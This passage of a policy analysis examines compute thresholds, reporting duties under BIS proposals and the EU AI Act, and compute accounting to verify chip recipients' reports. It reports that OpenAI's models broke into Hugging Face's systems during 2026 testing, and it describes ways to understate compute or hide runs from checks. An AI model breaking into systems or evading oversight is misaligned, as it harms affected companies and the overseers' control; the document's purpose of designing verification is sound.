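Suppose the example data centre uses all its 50,000 chips on one run for 60 days, which is 5,184,000 seconds. The Commission takes the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴. At 40 per cent utilisation:

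50,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run is 3 per cent over the American threshold, so a small change in the inputs could put it under. At 38 per cent utilisation, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁵ and the owner would not have to report the run.

Both constants are easy to get wrong. Nvidia's product literature gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on the same 16-bit numbers, because it assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. BIS ruled out this assumption for its cluster test with the words "without sparsity". Using the higher figure in the formula would double the calculated size of the run. Common monitoring software defines "utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip is running any program, which often exceeds 90 per cent, while the formula needs the share of peak speed. Entering 95 per cent instead of 40 would raise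 the example's total to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The architecture-based approach ignores the chips and works from the model. For many language models the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be approximated as C = 6PD, where C is the total number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. In the forward pass, the software runs a token through the network and uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. In the backward pass, it works out how to correct each parameter, which takes about four more operations and brings the total to six. The approximation counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as BIS's proposal also required. Engineers who count the pair as one operation would report half the total.

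Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so such a model could plausibly be the product of the 60-day run. An authority with both figures can compare them, but the approximation holds only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

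The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to show the difference. The Chinese company's model has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold. Counting only the active ones, which is correct, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in that time, so the lower total implies a utilisation of about a third, which is ordinary for large runs. The higher total would have been physically impossible in the declared hours.

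Developers may use either approach, or another, if their best estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They have to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers have to make the estimate before training is complete. The margin is wide enough that many runs could fall on either side of a threshold. If a developer declares 1.03 × 10²⁶, the true total could be anywhere from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶. An authority that allows the same error but wants reports of every run above 10²⁶ would have to set its reporting threshold at about 7.7 × 10²⁵.

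### Capacity lines and run lines catch different recipients

The threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP in section 744.24 measures capacity. It equals roughly 750 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the line with more than frontier training runs in mind. Its preamble describes the target as computing power that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". Several hundred H100s can serve a strong model to many users or adapt an existing model to a new purpose, but they can't produce a frontier model from scratch on any commercial schedule.

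The table below compares four recipients with the numerical thresholds, regardless of which country's law applies to them. Utilisation in training is 40 per cent.

| Recipient | Run above 10²⁵ | Run above 10²⁶ | Cluster above 10²⁰ per second | 12 million TPP for restricted companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example data centre, own 60-day run, no restricted customers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer renting 10,000 H100s for a 30-day run | Yes, by 3 per cent | No | No | No |
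| Operator of 110,000 H100s that only serves users, none restricted | No | No | Yes | No |
| Restricted company renting 800 H100s for a 90-day run | No | No | No | Yes |

A supplier deciding whether to ship knows how many chips the buyer wants, but not what the buyer will train two years later. The rules can therefore use a threshold on chip capacity to determine which buyers must accept a reporting duty when they place the order, and a threshold on compute per training run to determine when those buyers must report.

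The two lines should be set so that nobody below the capacity line could reach the run line in a realistic time. If developers won't let a run last longer than six months, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 16,000 H100s, or 260 million TPP. The cluster line that BIS proposed in 2024 was about six times that capacity, which is why it would have missed the example data centre. The line in force since November is about a twentieth of 260 million TPP. If BIS used it to require reports on training runs, most of the recipients could never do a run large enough to declare.

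Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the 12 million figure and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027, so both could still change.

### Where honest counts differ

#### Repeated operations

Training software normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass, but it can save memory by discarding them and calculating them again. If it recalculates all of them, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. A count based on chip-hours includes this extra work because the chips spend time on it, while the 6 × P × D approximation leaves it out.

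The European Commission tells developers that they need not count recalculation toward their compute totals. In the example, a developer that recalculated everything could lower its declared total from 1.03 × 10²⁶ to about 7.7 × 10²⁵ by leaving recalculation out, and so drop below the American threshold. Developers usually recalculate only part of the results, so the difference tends to be smaller. BIS's proposal had no rule on recalculation.

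#### Number formats

Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100, for example, can do about twice as many on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Neither BIS nor the Commission gives the shorter operations less weight, so a developer that trains in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could reach 10²⁶ with the same chips in about half the time. The choice also affects the cluster test. The example data centre's peak is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16 bits and 9.9 × 10¹⁹ in 8 bits, and the 8-bit figure is 1 per cent below the proposed threshold.

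TPP avoids the problem because it multiplies speed by bit length, so halving the length while doubling the speed leaves it unchanged. An authority that counts plain operations should at least require the peak speed and the utilisation to use the same number format. Otherwise a developer could measure utilisation against the 8-bit peak, multiply it by the 16-bit peak and halve its reported total without entering a false number.

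#### Failed and experimental runs

Developers test designs on a small scale before a large run, and some large runs fail. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from the results, a rule that excludes most such experiments. DeepSeek likewise left earlier research and experiments out of its published chip-hours.

BIS's proposal, by contrast, applied to anyone "conducting any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, so a failed run of that size would have been reportable even if it produced no model. This rule is better for early warning because an authority can't know in advance which runs will succeed.

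Some researchers already list these items separately. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an academic study of how AI agents learn from practice, used about 61,000 H100-hours in total, roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Of the 48,000 hours for the original experiments, about 1,000 went on failed runs, pilots and calibration. Generating synthetic tasks took a further 3,500 hours and about $2,800 in fees for other companies' models. A count of the researchers' own chip-hours would miss the computing those fees paid for. The shares are probably different at a frontier company, but the study shows that a developer can keep such a breakdown without special equipment.

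#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

After the main training run, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and further training strengthens the approaches that scored well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and a count based on the tokens used for learning would miss most of that computing.

Under the Commission's rule for synthetic data (training material produced by a model), a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes six. If the samples are of equal length, the full count is 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260 units. A developer that applied the formula 6 × P × D to the ten chosen samples would report only 60.

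The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public data. Developers may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's attempts, and the training of a parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A recipient can therefore obtain a capable model while declaring much less compute than went into that model and the ones it was built from.

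American texts differ on whether to count the compute from separate training stages together. BIS defined training to include reinforcement learning, but it applied its threshold to "any" run and gave no rule for combining runs. A developer with a main run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a later stage of 4 × 10²⁵ could have argued that neither was reportable. California and the EU both include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so they would count 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

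#### Starting from someone else's model

A recipient can also download a model with published parameters and continue training it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's test, under which a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵. BIS counted only a company's own run, so the same modification would have been far below its threshold. This gap in the BIS rule is serious for a condition on chip sales, because a buyer with a modest number of chips has the most to gain from building on a published model.

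#### Several sites

When a developer spreads a run over several sites or cloud companies, each operator can count only its own share, so the developer has to be responsible for the total.

### Total compute as a sign of danger

Even an accurate count would be only indirect evidence of what a model can do. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which models improve predictably as developers use more parameters, data and compute. Erben and colleagues regard training compute as the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and it rises with cost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 72 million chip-hours in the example would cost $144 million, so the rule would not apply to universities and small firms.

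Scher and Thiergart acknowledge in the same study that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Progress used to come mainly from larger main runs, but part of it now comes from synthetic data, reinforcement learning and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of the last technique, and the compute used at that stage is not training compute. Scher and Thiergart designed their checks around large main runs, but they call the size of a run only "sometimes" a proxy for risk and expect that agreements may later have to cover the other stages.

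#### Less compute for the same capability

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that eight-month pace had continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have needed about 10²⁵ by January 2026. The estimate is based on standard language tests, so it may not hold for the dangerous abilities that most concern governments.

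DeepSeek-V3, for example, did better than the original GPT-4 on widely used tests with about a sixth of the training compute that Belfield attributes to GPT-4, and it stayed under the European threshold. A company's newest model also may not be the one that used the most training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the stages after the main run. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because OpenAI could later scale up both the main run and the later stages.

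#### More models over each line

Although a given level of capability now takes less compute, the largest developers have kept building bigger models, so fixed thresholds catch more of them. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, when only a handful were thought to exceed 10²⁶. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models could pass the European threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

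Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention. By that standard, 10²⁵ FLOP was already too low in 2025, and 10²⁶ may become too low within a few years. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture a steadier number of models. With the threshold at a tenth of that run's compute, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year.

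#### Which way to move the line

These findings lead to opposite adjustments. An authority that wants early warning of the next most powerful model should raise its threshold as the largest runs grow, or it will collect reports on ordinary models. An authority that wants to keep a known dangerous ability from barred buyers should lower its threshold, because those buyers need less compute each year to gain that ability. The main difficulty in using a figure such as 10²⁶ for exports, when American officials chose it for domestic early warning, is that one threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

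Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a threshold is only a first filter. Under European law, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the line. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as an imperfect indicator for now, since developers already have to track it, for instance to work out their energy use. It asks for an alternative based on capabilities, but concedes that current capability tests go out of date quickly and lack a common standard. Such tests also need a model to examine, so they could sort models after training but could not replace notice of a planned run.

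The other defence is that governments can revise the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when technology makes that necessary, and BIS said in 2024 that it expected to update its own. The European record is not encouraging so far. In February 2026, an internal note listed a threshold review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

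The Diffusion Rule had a more automatic method for raising the threshold. It exempted models with published parameters from its export control, along with any closed model less powerful than the best published one, even if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would in effect have risen whenever someone released a stronger open model, without a new rule. This method helps with early warning but does nothing to stop a barred buyer from catching up, and officials would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful. BIS removed the control on parameters in November 2026, as Holland & Knight records, before anyone had tested the method.

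A reporting condition in a chip licence or supply contract could avoid some of this delay by referring to a threshold and counting rules that BIS publishes each year, instead of fixing 10²⁶ in the text. It could also let BIS ask about smaller runs that start from a published model or rely heavily on synthetic data, because the declared total is least informative in those two cases.

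## Choosing what the report must contain, and what it reveals

What an authority can learn from companies that meet the reporting threshold depends on the questions it asks. The most complete US set of questions is in a rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 but never finalised. BIS wrote the rule for US companies, so some of the questions are poorly suited to foreign chip buyers.

### How the 2024 proposal would have worked

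A company with a run or cluster above the thresholds would have emailed BIS up to four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have listed the runs and clusters the company planned for the next six months. The company would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, then 14 days to correct any answers that BIS found incomplete and seven days, or longer on request, to clarify them.

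The Federal Register text lists the topics that the questions had to cover and lets BIS add others, but BIS did not publish a form. The agency estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time.

A company whose last reportable run appeared in an April 2025 notice would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, until January 2027. A new reportable run in that time would have restarted the seven quarters.

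### What each question reveals

#### Current and planned training

BIS would have asked about any current or planned work on training a dual-use foundation model, but the rule did not specify which figures a company had to supply. The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers was more specific, and someone designing a reporting requirement could borrow its list: the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the type of chip.

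An authority learns from these figures how large the run is, when it will happen and how much of the developer's hardware it will occupy. It can also compare them with earlier reports to see whether the developer's runs are approaching the size of the world's largest.

A training run's total compute does not show what the model is for. The European Commission's guidelines give the examples of a language model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is probably general-purpose, and a model trained with the same amount to transcribe speech, which may be able to do nothing else. The total also does not show what data the model was trained on. A run that included large amounts of genetic data could have the same total as one that used only web pages. A designer of reporting rules who wants to know the purpose and the data has to ask for them separately, and will get the developer's own description.

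BIS wanted this information partly to decide whether American industry needed help to build models for the armed forces. That reason doesn't apply to foreign developers, but the figures are still suitable for foreign recipients to report because they are short, reveal little about the developer's methods, and let an authority compare them with the number of chips the recipient bought.

The owner of a data centre may not know the size of a tenant's training run, so the condition has to require the owner to write the same reporting duty into its rental contracts.

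#### Physical and cyber protection

The proposal covered protection of the training process and the finished parameters. An intruder could sabotage training, for example by altering the data so that the model misbehaves when it is given a certain phrase, or could steal the parameters and use the model without training it. BIS wanted to know which models were secure enough for products the armed forces rely on.

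An authority learns from the written answers which precautions the company claims to take, such as encryption, access controls and guards, but not whether they work. The company itself may not know that someone has already copied its model.

Security against model theft also matters at foreign sites, because a barred company that steals a model gains the benefit of the chips without renting any. The January 2026 conditions on chips for China already require the recipient to show adequate security procedures. However, giving another country's government a detailed account of a company's defences is risky. An independent auditor's certificate that names the standard and the inspection date would give BIS most of what it needs.

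#### Ownership of the parameters

BIS would have asked who owned a model's parameters and who possessed them. The answers can differ, since a developer may own a model while a cloud company stores it and a business partner holds a copy.

This question suits a foreign recipient because the answer links a run to whoever is behind it. Section 744.24 counts computing that a customer uses to train a model for a restricted company. A supplier that looks only at its list of tenants could miss such an arrangement, but a truthful answer about ownership would reveal it.

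The answer cannot rule out an undeclared copy, because a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Ownership can also change after the report, so the condition would have to require notice of later transfers.

#### Safety tests

The proposal asked for the results of red-teaming, a structured effort to find flaws and dangerous abilities in an AI system. BIS wanted to know whether a model could make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The proposal also asked companies to describe what they had done to reduce any dangers they found.

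An authority can learn most about what a model can do from the developer's test results, but these depend on how hard the developer looked. A team could truthfully report finding nothing after two days of testing on biology or after three months. To interpret the result, an authority would need the report to include the method, the time spent and the testers' access to the model. A company giving notice of a planned run has no results for the finished model yet.

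Results of weapons-related capability tests are the least suitable field to require from a foreign recipient, because BIS would be asking a company to tell another government which weapons-related tasks its model can perform. The recipient could instead give the results to its own government, which would confirm to BIS that competent testers had done the work. This would require an agreement between the two governments and people in the recipient's government who can judge the tests.

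#### Clusters

In its explanation of the proposed rule, BIS repeated the executive order's requirement to report each large cluster's location and total computing power, but it left clusters out of the list of topics that its questions had to cover. The list was open-ended, so BIS could still have asked about them. A designer should write cluster location and computing power into the reporting condition itself.

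A site's total computing power sets an upper limit on the training that could take place there, and its address tells inspectors where to go, but neither shows who is using the chips. The example data centre's 50,000 H100s could be training the owner's model, serving 30 small firms or working for one tenant that acts for a restricted company, and the cluster's entry would be the same in each case. The entry is much more useful if the report also lists the customers and the chip-hours each one used.

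Location and capacity are suitable things for a foreign recipient to report, since the exporter already knows much of this from the sale. A requirement to report them would need a lower threshold than the one BIS proposed.

### Confidentiality and the results of the 2024 survey

BIS described the answers as extremely sensitive and promised to protect them under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. The proposal did not promise that BIS would keep the answers out of its other decisions, such as those on export licences. This omission matters more to a foreign company whose next shipment depends on BIS. Reports filed under an export licence would instead fall under a confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Secretary of Commerce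 release information in the national interest.

The same confidentiality helps explain why the public knows so little about the survey BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) gave no results from the survey. BIS does not appear to have published the answers, a summary of them or the number of companies that replied.

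The proposed rule gives only indirect evidence of what BIS learned. Eight months after the survey, BIS still estimated the number of companies above its thresholds as zero to 15, and it cited a public list compiled by Epoch AI as evidence on existing models. Officials may have learned much that they could not publish, but without the results, nobody outside the government can tell whether the questions produced useful answers or whether BIS could detect false ones.

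### Notice before, during and after a run

Advance notice gives an authority time to act. Under the BIS timetable, a company that planned well ahead would have declared a run three to six months before it started. The company might still enlarge, postpone or cancel the run after declaring it.

The quarterly timetable worked less well for runs that a company decided on quickly. Suppose a developer decides on 20 April to start a 60-day run five days later. The run ends in late June, before the next notice is due on 15 July. If BIS sends its questions that day and the developer takes the full 30 days, the answers arrive in mid-August, about seven weeks after the run ended. The proposal's wording made this worse, because BIS's explanation said companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as plans, but the rule's instructions for the notice mentioned only activities planned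 for the next six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked BIS to include past activities explicitly.

It also asked BIS to make companies disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it. Events in 2026 strengthened the case for such notice during a run. In July, during testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhang Ying writes in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, that safety experts found OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. Under the BIS timetable, a developer in that position could have waited for the next quarterly notice, and would have described the behaviour only in reply to BIS's questions.

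Notice during a run also lets inspectors compare the report with machines that are still working, whereas after the run they depend on records.

A report filed after the run replaces estimates with actual totals and can include the results of safety tests. It comes too late to affect the training, but an authority can still ask for better protection or more tests before release. According to Zhang, the main disclosure duties in US state laws apply even later, when a developer deploys a model.

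A chip-sale condition could combine the three at little extra cost. Before the run, the recipient would report its planned size, dates and number of chips. It would send a short message within a week if the run grew by more than a set percentage, moved to another site or produced a model that behaved dangerously. Within 30 days of the run's end, it would file the actual figures. A recipient that announced a run on 35,000 chips and later declared 20,000 would have to explain how the other 15,000 had been used.

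### The European duty to notify

The European Union already has a reporting duty, although it is not tied to chip sales. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will.

The second trigger can bring the deadline forward to before training starts. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a large run's total compute before they begin, because they set aside chips for it in advance. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify. If it is under, they must track their compute and notify if the forecast rises above the threshold. A run on 35,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on its ninth day. Two weeks after the crossing would be about day 23, but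 a developer who had planned the run would have to notify earlier.

#### Contents of the notification

The European notification is much shorter than the report BIS had in mind. The developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. The guidelines do not require the developer to say where the chips are or who owns the parameters.

Developers who contest their classification argue that their model does not pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission advises them to include actual or forecast test results, the number of parameters, and details of the data and training methods in their notifications. The most detailed notifications are therefore likely to come from developers who want to avoid the extra duties.

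The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs developers to file notifications and reports of serious incidents through a secure platform called EU SEND. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also file a safety framework and a report on each model.

#### Models that stay in the laboratory

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (Springlex, *Article 52 Procedure*, an unofficial copy of the text). Zhang concludes that it is open to interpretation whether duties such as safety testing apply to a model that a company is still testing and does not intend to release.

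The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning when the large training run starts and expect developers to give notice before the run ends. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and the argument for early notice is weaker when a developer never intends to sell the model. If the owner of the example data centre trained a model only for customers in Asia, it would probably have nothing to notify in Europe. A chip-sale condition can avoid this problem by requiring a report whenever such a run takes place, whether or not the developer releases the model.

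#### The record so far

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission reports that its AI Office has received information from developers and held technical discussions with them since 2025, but it does not say how many notifications it has received. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

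In March 2026, before enforcement began, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an official's complaint that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Commission can designate a model without being notified of it, but it had postponed work on the detailed criteria for designation, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

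The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, concerned a missing notification, so they don't show how well the Commission can find a training run that a developer did not declare.

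### A specimen report

Suppose the owner of the example data centre has accepted a reporting condition and files a closing report on a 90-day run. The report covers the BIS topics, adds the figures from the cloud proposal and accounts for the rest of the site's chip-hours. All entries are invented.

In the last column, "from outside" means an authority could test the entry against suppliers' records, satellite images, public registers or similar evidence. "With help" means the recipient would have to open its records, machines or premises. "On trust" means the authority has no dependable way to expose a careful lie.

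| Line | Entry | How an authority could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 50,000 H100s, with serial numbers | From outside, against sales records; with help, to confirm that they are still there |
| Site | One address, with coordinates | From outside |
| Peak speed | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16 bits, without sparsity | From outside, by calculation from the chips held |
| Dates of the run | 1 February to 1 May 2027 | With help, from the site's job records |
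| Chips on the run | 35,000 | With help |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent | With help, from readings taken at the chips |
| Compute, counted from chips | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | With help, because it depends on the three entries above |
| Size of model | 500 billion parameters, dense | With help, by examining the model |
| Text processed | 36 trillion tokens | On trust, beyond a check against the compute total |
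| Purpose | General-purpose language model for business customers | On trust during the run; with help afterwards, by testing the model |
| Training data | Public web pages, licensed books and 10 per cent synthetic text | On trust |
| Parameters | Owned by the site's owner; two copies, both on site | With help for the declared copies; on trust that there are no others |
| Protection | Independent audit passed in December 2026 | With help, from the auditor |
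| Safety tests | Biology and hacking tests completed; results with the host government | With help, from the host government |
| Customers | 14 companies, none restricted | With help, from contracts; partly from outside, through company registers |
| Other chip-hours | 25 million serving customers; 7.4 million idle or under repair | With help |
| Other runs above the threshold | None, at this site or elsewhere | With help at this site; on trust elsewhere |

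From outside, an authority can check only entries about hardware. These show what the site could do in 90 days, but establishing what it did requires the recipient's cooperation. Even then, the authority largely has to trust the recipient about the training data and any hidden copies of the model.

The declared parameters and tokens in the specimen give 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which agrees with the count from the chips. An honest mistake would probably make the two counts differ, but their agreement is weak evidence against deliberate falsehood, because a dishonest owner could choose a number of tokens to match the chip total.

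The line on other runs is also easy to misread. If the owner reports "none", an authority could check that for this site by compute accounting, but it could not rule out a run the same owner did on rented chips in another country unless the cloud company there also reported its customers' use.

If a recipient will not accept the whole form, the designer should drop the detailed test results and the description of defences before dropping the chip and chip-hour lines. BIS could do little to verify written accounts of tests or defences, but it could check the other declarations against the chip and chip-hour lines.

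## Checking reports against chip counts and electricity use

An authority can most easily check the chips and chip-hours in a report, using a method called compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this, all meant to show that the owner had too few chip-hours left over for a hidden training run. Electricity use gives a rougher check on the same figures, from a source the owner does not fully control.

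### Compute accounting step by step

Suppose the owner of the example data centre reports that it did no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day quarter, because the site was mostly serving customers. The authority would take four steps.

1. Establish the stock. Sales records show that the site received 50,000 H100s.
2. Work out what the stock could have done. The chips had 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, which the counting formula turns into about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.
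3. Subtract the uses that the owner can prove. Contracts, billing records and a re-run of sample jobs show that 60 per cent of the chip-hours, or 64.8 million, went on serving users.
4. Compare the remainder with the threshold. The other 43.2 million chip-hours could have produced about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The remainder is too small for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the report passes. If the next quarter's remainder is the same, the two add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is enough for such a run. Developers save a model's parameters at intervals and can resume training from a saved copy, so a run can start in one quarter and finish in the next. An authority that cleared each quarter separately would miss a run split this way.

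The authority therefore has to add up remainders over a period as long as the longest run it considers plausible. The longer the period, the larger the share of the site's work the owner has to prove. The table gives this share, rounded up, for the example data centre at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Period | What the site could do | Share to verify, to rule out a run of 10²⁶ | Share to verify, to rule out a run of 10²⁵ |
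|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 35% | 94% |
| 180 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 68% | 97% |
| One year | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 84% | 99% |

Compute accounting works best when the threshold is high relative to the site's capacity. At the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the owner would have to explain nearly every chip-hour, and ordinary record-keeping errors could exceed the allowance for unexplained use. A site with fewer than about 8,000 H100s could not finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so an authority could leave it out if it stood alone. But an owner can combine several such sites at some loss of efficiency, so the authority has to add up the unexplained compute across everything one owner controls or rents.

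#### Which utilisation to assume

The 40 per cent in the second step is an average for large runs, and an owner hiding a run might do better. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach around 50 per cent in training. At that rate the quarter's remainder could hold 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below the 10²⁶ threshold, which would take 65 per cent to reach. The number format matters more, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A hidden 8-bit run could therefore reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter at 40 per cent utilisation. An authority that counts all operations alike has to use the 8-bit peak to calculate the remainder, even though most honest owners will have trained in 16 bits.

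#### Proving that chips served users

The third step is difficult because proving that chips served users does not prove that serving kept them busy. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well engineers have arranged it. An owner could claim a large number of chip-hours for a light job and use the spare capacity to train a model.

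One of their remedies is to start from the operations that the declared work required and to assume that the owner did it efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best plausible utilisation)

Suppose the customers' requests in the example took 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 64.8 million chip-hours, that is a utilisation of 10 per cent, which is plausible for a service that has to answer quickly. If an efficient operator could have reached 20 per cent, the same requests needed only 32.4 million chip-hours. The authority would add the other 32.4 million to the remainder, bringing it to 75.6 million chip-hours, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner's report would now fail solely because of the higher assumed utilisation.

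This method catches padding but penalises an honest owner whose software is slow, or who keeps chips free so customers don't have to wait. Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice, not a theoretical maximum, and give technical help to operators who fall short. A recipient might welcome the help, but some export officials would dislike the supplier's government helping the recipient make better use of the chips.

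### Establishing the stock

These checks all depend on the first step, knowing how many chips the site has. If it has 10,000 chips that the authority does not know about, the sums can balance while an unreported training run uses them.

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, and public evidence shows that sales records can account for most chips but not all. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. The count attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. By the paper's guess, further work would still leave about a million chips unexplained, which is 20 times the example data centre's stock.

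Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for the largest sites. BIS and exporters can do better than outside researchers because they hold the invoices, but an invoice records only the delivery. Afterwards, chips may sit in a warehouse waiting for power, break down, or be moved elsewhere.

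An inspector can test the records without counting all 50,000 chips by drawing 300 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asking to see those chips. If 500 chips (1 per cent) were missing, the chance that all 300 would still be there is about 5 per cent. A sample of 60 would be about as likely to reveal a loss of 5 per cent. The sample has to be random, and the owner must not have time to bring in chips from elsewhere.

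By sampling from the sales records, an inspector can find chips that have left the site, but not extra chips, such as smuggled ones that were never invoiced to the owner. To find those, the inspector has to pick servers on the floor and check their serial numbers against the records, or look for other signs that the site is doing more work than its declared chips could do, such as high electricity use.

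### From megawatts to chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the power for the rest of the server and the network might add 400 watts, bringing the computing equipment to 1.1 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and losses in the building's electrical system add more. In its survey of 99 AI data centres, Epoch AI puts a site's total power at 20 to 50 per cent above that of its computing equipment, and the sites' combined figures imply about 30 per cent. Adding 30 per cent gives roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 70 megawatts for the example data centre with everything running.

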